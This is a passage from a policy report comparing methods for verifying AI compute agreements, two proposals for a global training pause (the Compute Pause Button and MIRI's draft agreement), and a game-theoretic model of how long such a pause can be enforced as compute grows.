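| Auditors with employee-like access | What a run or model was for | In use, voluntarily |
| Whistleblowers | Breaches that staff know about | Possible now; depends on legal protection |
| Cloud records | Who rented which chips, and when | Records exist; global checking is only a design |
| External power probe | Whether a chip is training | Demonstrated on one chip at a time |
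| Chip's own reports | The same, if the software is honest | Demonstrated on nine GPU types |
| Network taps and repeated calculations | Whether samples match the declared work | Designed; not mature |
| Chip-level metering | How much computing took place | Counters exist; secure limits only designed |
| Time-limited licences | Whether a chip has permission to run | Designed |
| Attestation and cryptographic proofs | Which declared software or calculation ran | Basic attestation in use; proofs for large AI workloads not mature |

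IFP reports that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification of AI. It proposes a consortium of government and industry to build shared test clusters and a data centre whose work outsiders can verify. The proposal also includes a contest in which teams would make mock agreements about their computing and win prizes for breaking them undetected or for proving that another team broke them.

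### Two designs for a wider stop

Al Ramiah and colleagues combine several of these methods in a "Compute Pause Button", which would stop training above a set amount of compute anywhere in the world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, has drafted a stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes it as a halt that could last decades.

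Both designs measure training in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations. Some other texts add a lower-case "s", which can cause confusion, so this report spells out "operations per second".

| | Compute Pause Button | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on a training run | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | Ban above 10^24; approval and monitoring from 10^22 |
| Limit on a cluster | 10^20 operations per second, as an example | At most 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites |
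| Who decides | Policymakers and regulators, with an expert panel to revise the limits | An Executive Council, at first the United States and China |
| Main means of control | Limits in chips, tracking of chips and buyers, export and production controls | Chip tracking, inspectors with physical access, bans on some research |

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, so the Pause Button's example for a cluster corresponds to about 100,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, such a cluster would reach the limit for a training run in about three days. Under MIRI's rules, 16 unmonitored H100s at the same efficiency would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

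MIRI's limit would prohibit retraining some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They also cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. After two years at that rate, a run at MIRI's limit could achieve what takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today, which is almost the Pause Button's figure. MIRI would therefore ban some research into better methods, while the Pause Button's designers would have experts lower the limit.

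Neither design requires a failed safety evaluation to start a pause. Al Ramiah and colleagues think evaluations can miss unknown dangers, so they would use evaluations to adjust the compute limit, not as the main trigger for a pause. Under MIRI's agreement, passing a few tests would not be enough to end the halt. The suggested conditions for ending it include a research field with years of success in aligning AI. Evaluators could still study existing models, because the agreement lets people continue to use them.

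The two designs have different ways of ordering a stop. The Pause Button could include hardware that shuts down large clusters remotely or automatically. MIRI's Executive Council would govern a standing ban on runs above the limit, so nobody would have to order each one stopped. Coalition authorities would decide whether to allow smaller runs that need approval.

Either system would require governments to collect a lot of information about companies. The Pause Button would track chips and their buyers, and its remote shutdown would be an obvious target for attackers. MIRI's inspectors would need continuing physical access to chips, at least at first, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge could leak secrets. Governments would also interview researchers and gather intelligence on them. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, but those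 people would lose some privacy and some freedom to choose their work.

MIRI's agreement would preserve today's AI services and exempt safe uses such as self-driving cars. But it would mean forgoing the benefits of more capable general models, and the United States would give up its lead. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the monitoring. They think the danger is greater without an agreement, because a handful of people could end up controlling superintelligent AI. Whether the agreement is worth these drawbacks depends largely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify it.

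### Less time to respond as compute grows

A long pause becomes harder to protect even if nobody breaks it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months ahead of the other, that stop capability research but continue safety research. If the country behind secretly resumed capability research on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. It would need more than six months because 81% of its early progress comes from the leader's ideas, and it has less to learn from them as it catches up.

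Compute continues to double every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips. It would catch up in 8.6 months if it started one year into the pause, and in 5.7 months if it started two years in. The visible gap between the countries stays the same, but the leader has less time to discover the breach and respond. Monitoring that takes ten months to find a breach would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. The change hardly matters for a pause of a few weeks, and two months of pausing would shorten the catch-up time by only about half a month.

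Gan then asks how long both countries would be willing to pay for enough monitoring. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time. If its rival does, the result is a race worth 1.0. Monitoring would find a breach at an average rate of m times a month, so the chance of finding it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Keeping the pause is at least as good as breaking it when

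mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383

Monitoring costs each country 27m, where m is the number of findings a month. Keeping the pause is worth 1.5 more than racing, so a country will pay for at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556, findings a month. Since m times the response time must be at least 0.383, the response time must be at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level in month 18.9, after which the example can no longer support cooperation.

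Even before then, the agreement can fail. Racing is always another equilibrium, and the lowest level of monitoring that deters a breach would miss one 68% of the time. That level is still enough to deter because the gain from cheating is modest compared with the loss if the rival responds. For a 90% chance of finding a breach within the first 12 months, a government would need a detection rate of about 0.19 a month, more than three times what either country would pay for.

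| Change to Gan's example | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---:|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

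Cheaper monitoring helps most in this table. Its result of 31.8 months is close to the end of the planned 36-month pause, when too little time remains for a secret programme to catch up. A promise to match the leader's safety research helps, as long as inspectors can verify it cheaply, because it makes keeping the pause safer for both countries. Better protection of the leader's ideas would also give the leader more time. Halving the rate at which those ideas reach the follower raises the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Limiting compute growth would directly slow the decline in response time.

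The month when cooperation ends depends heavily on assumptions nobody has measured. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring cost for illustration, and assumed that findings are always true and that the leader can restart immediately. Kimpson's false alarm shows why the assumption about findings matters. Gan's example also assumes a fixed 12 months for the follower to respond if the leader cheats. If the response time shrinks as compute grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, cooperation ends in month 12.4.

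The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that waits until the planned restart still reaches the final level of capability first. The assumption is justified only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example for military use.

The payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, but the chance in Gan's simulation is 80%. With the simulated risks, a race at the start would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let its rival advance than restart. The leader's threat to respond would not be credible until 6.1 months of safety research had made a race less dangerous. Cooperation could then last only until month 10.4.
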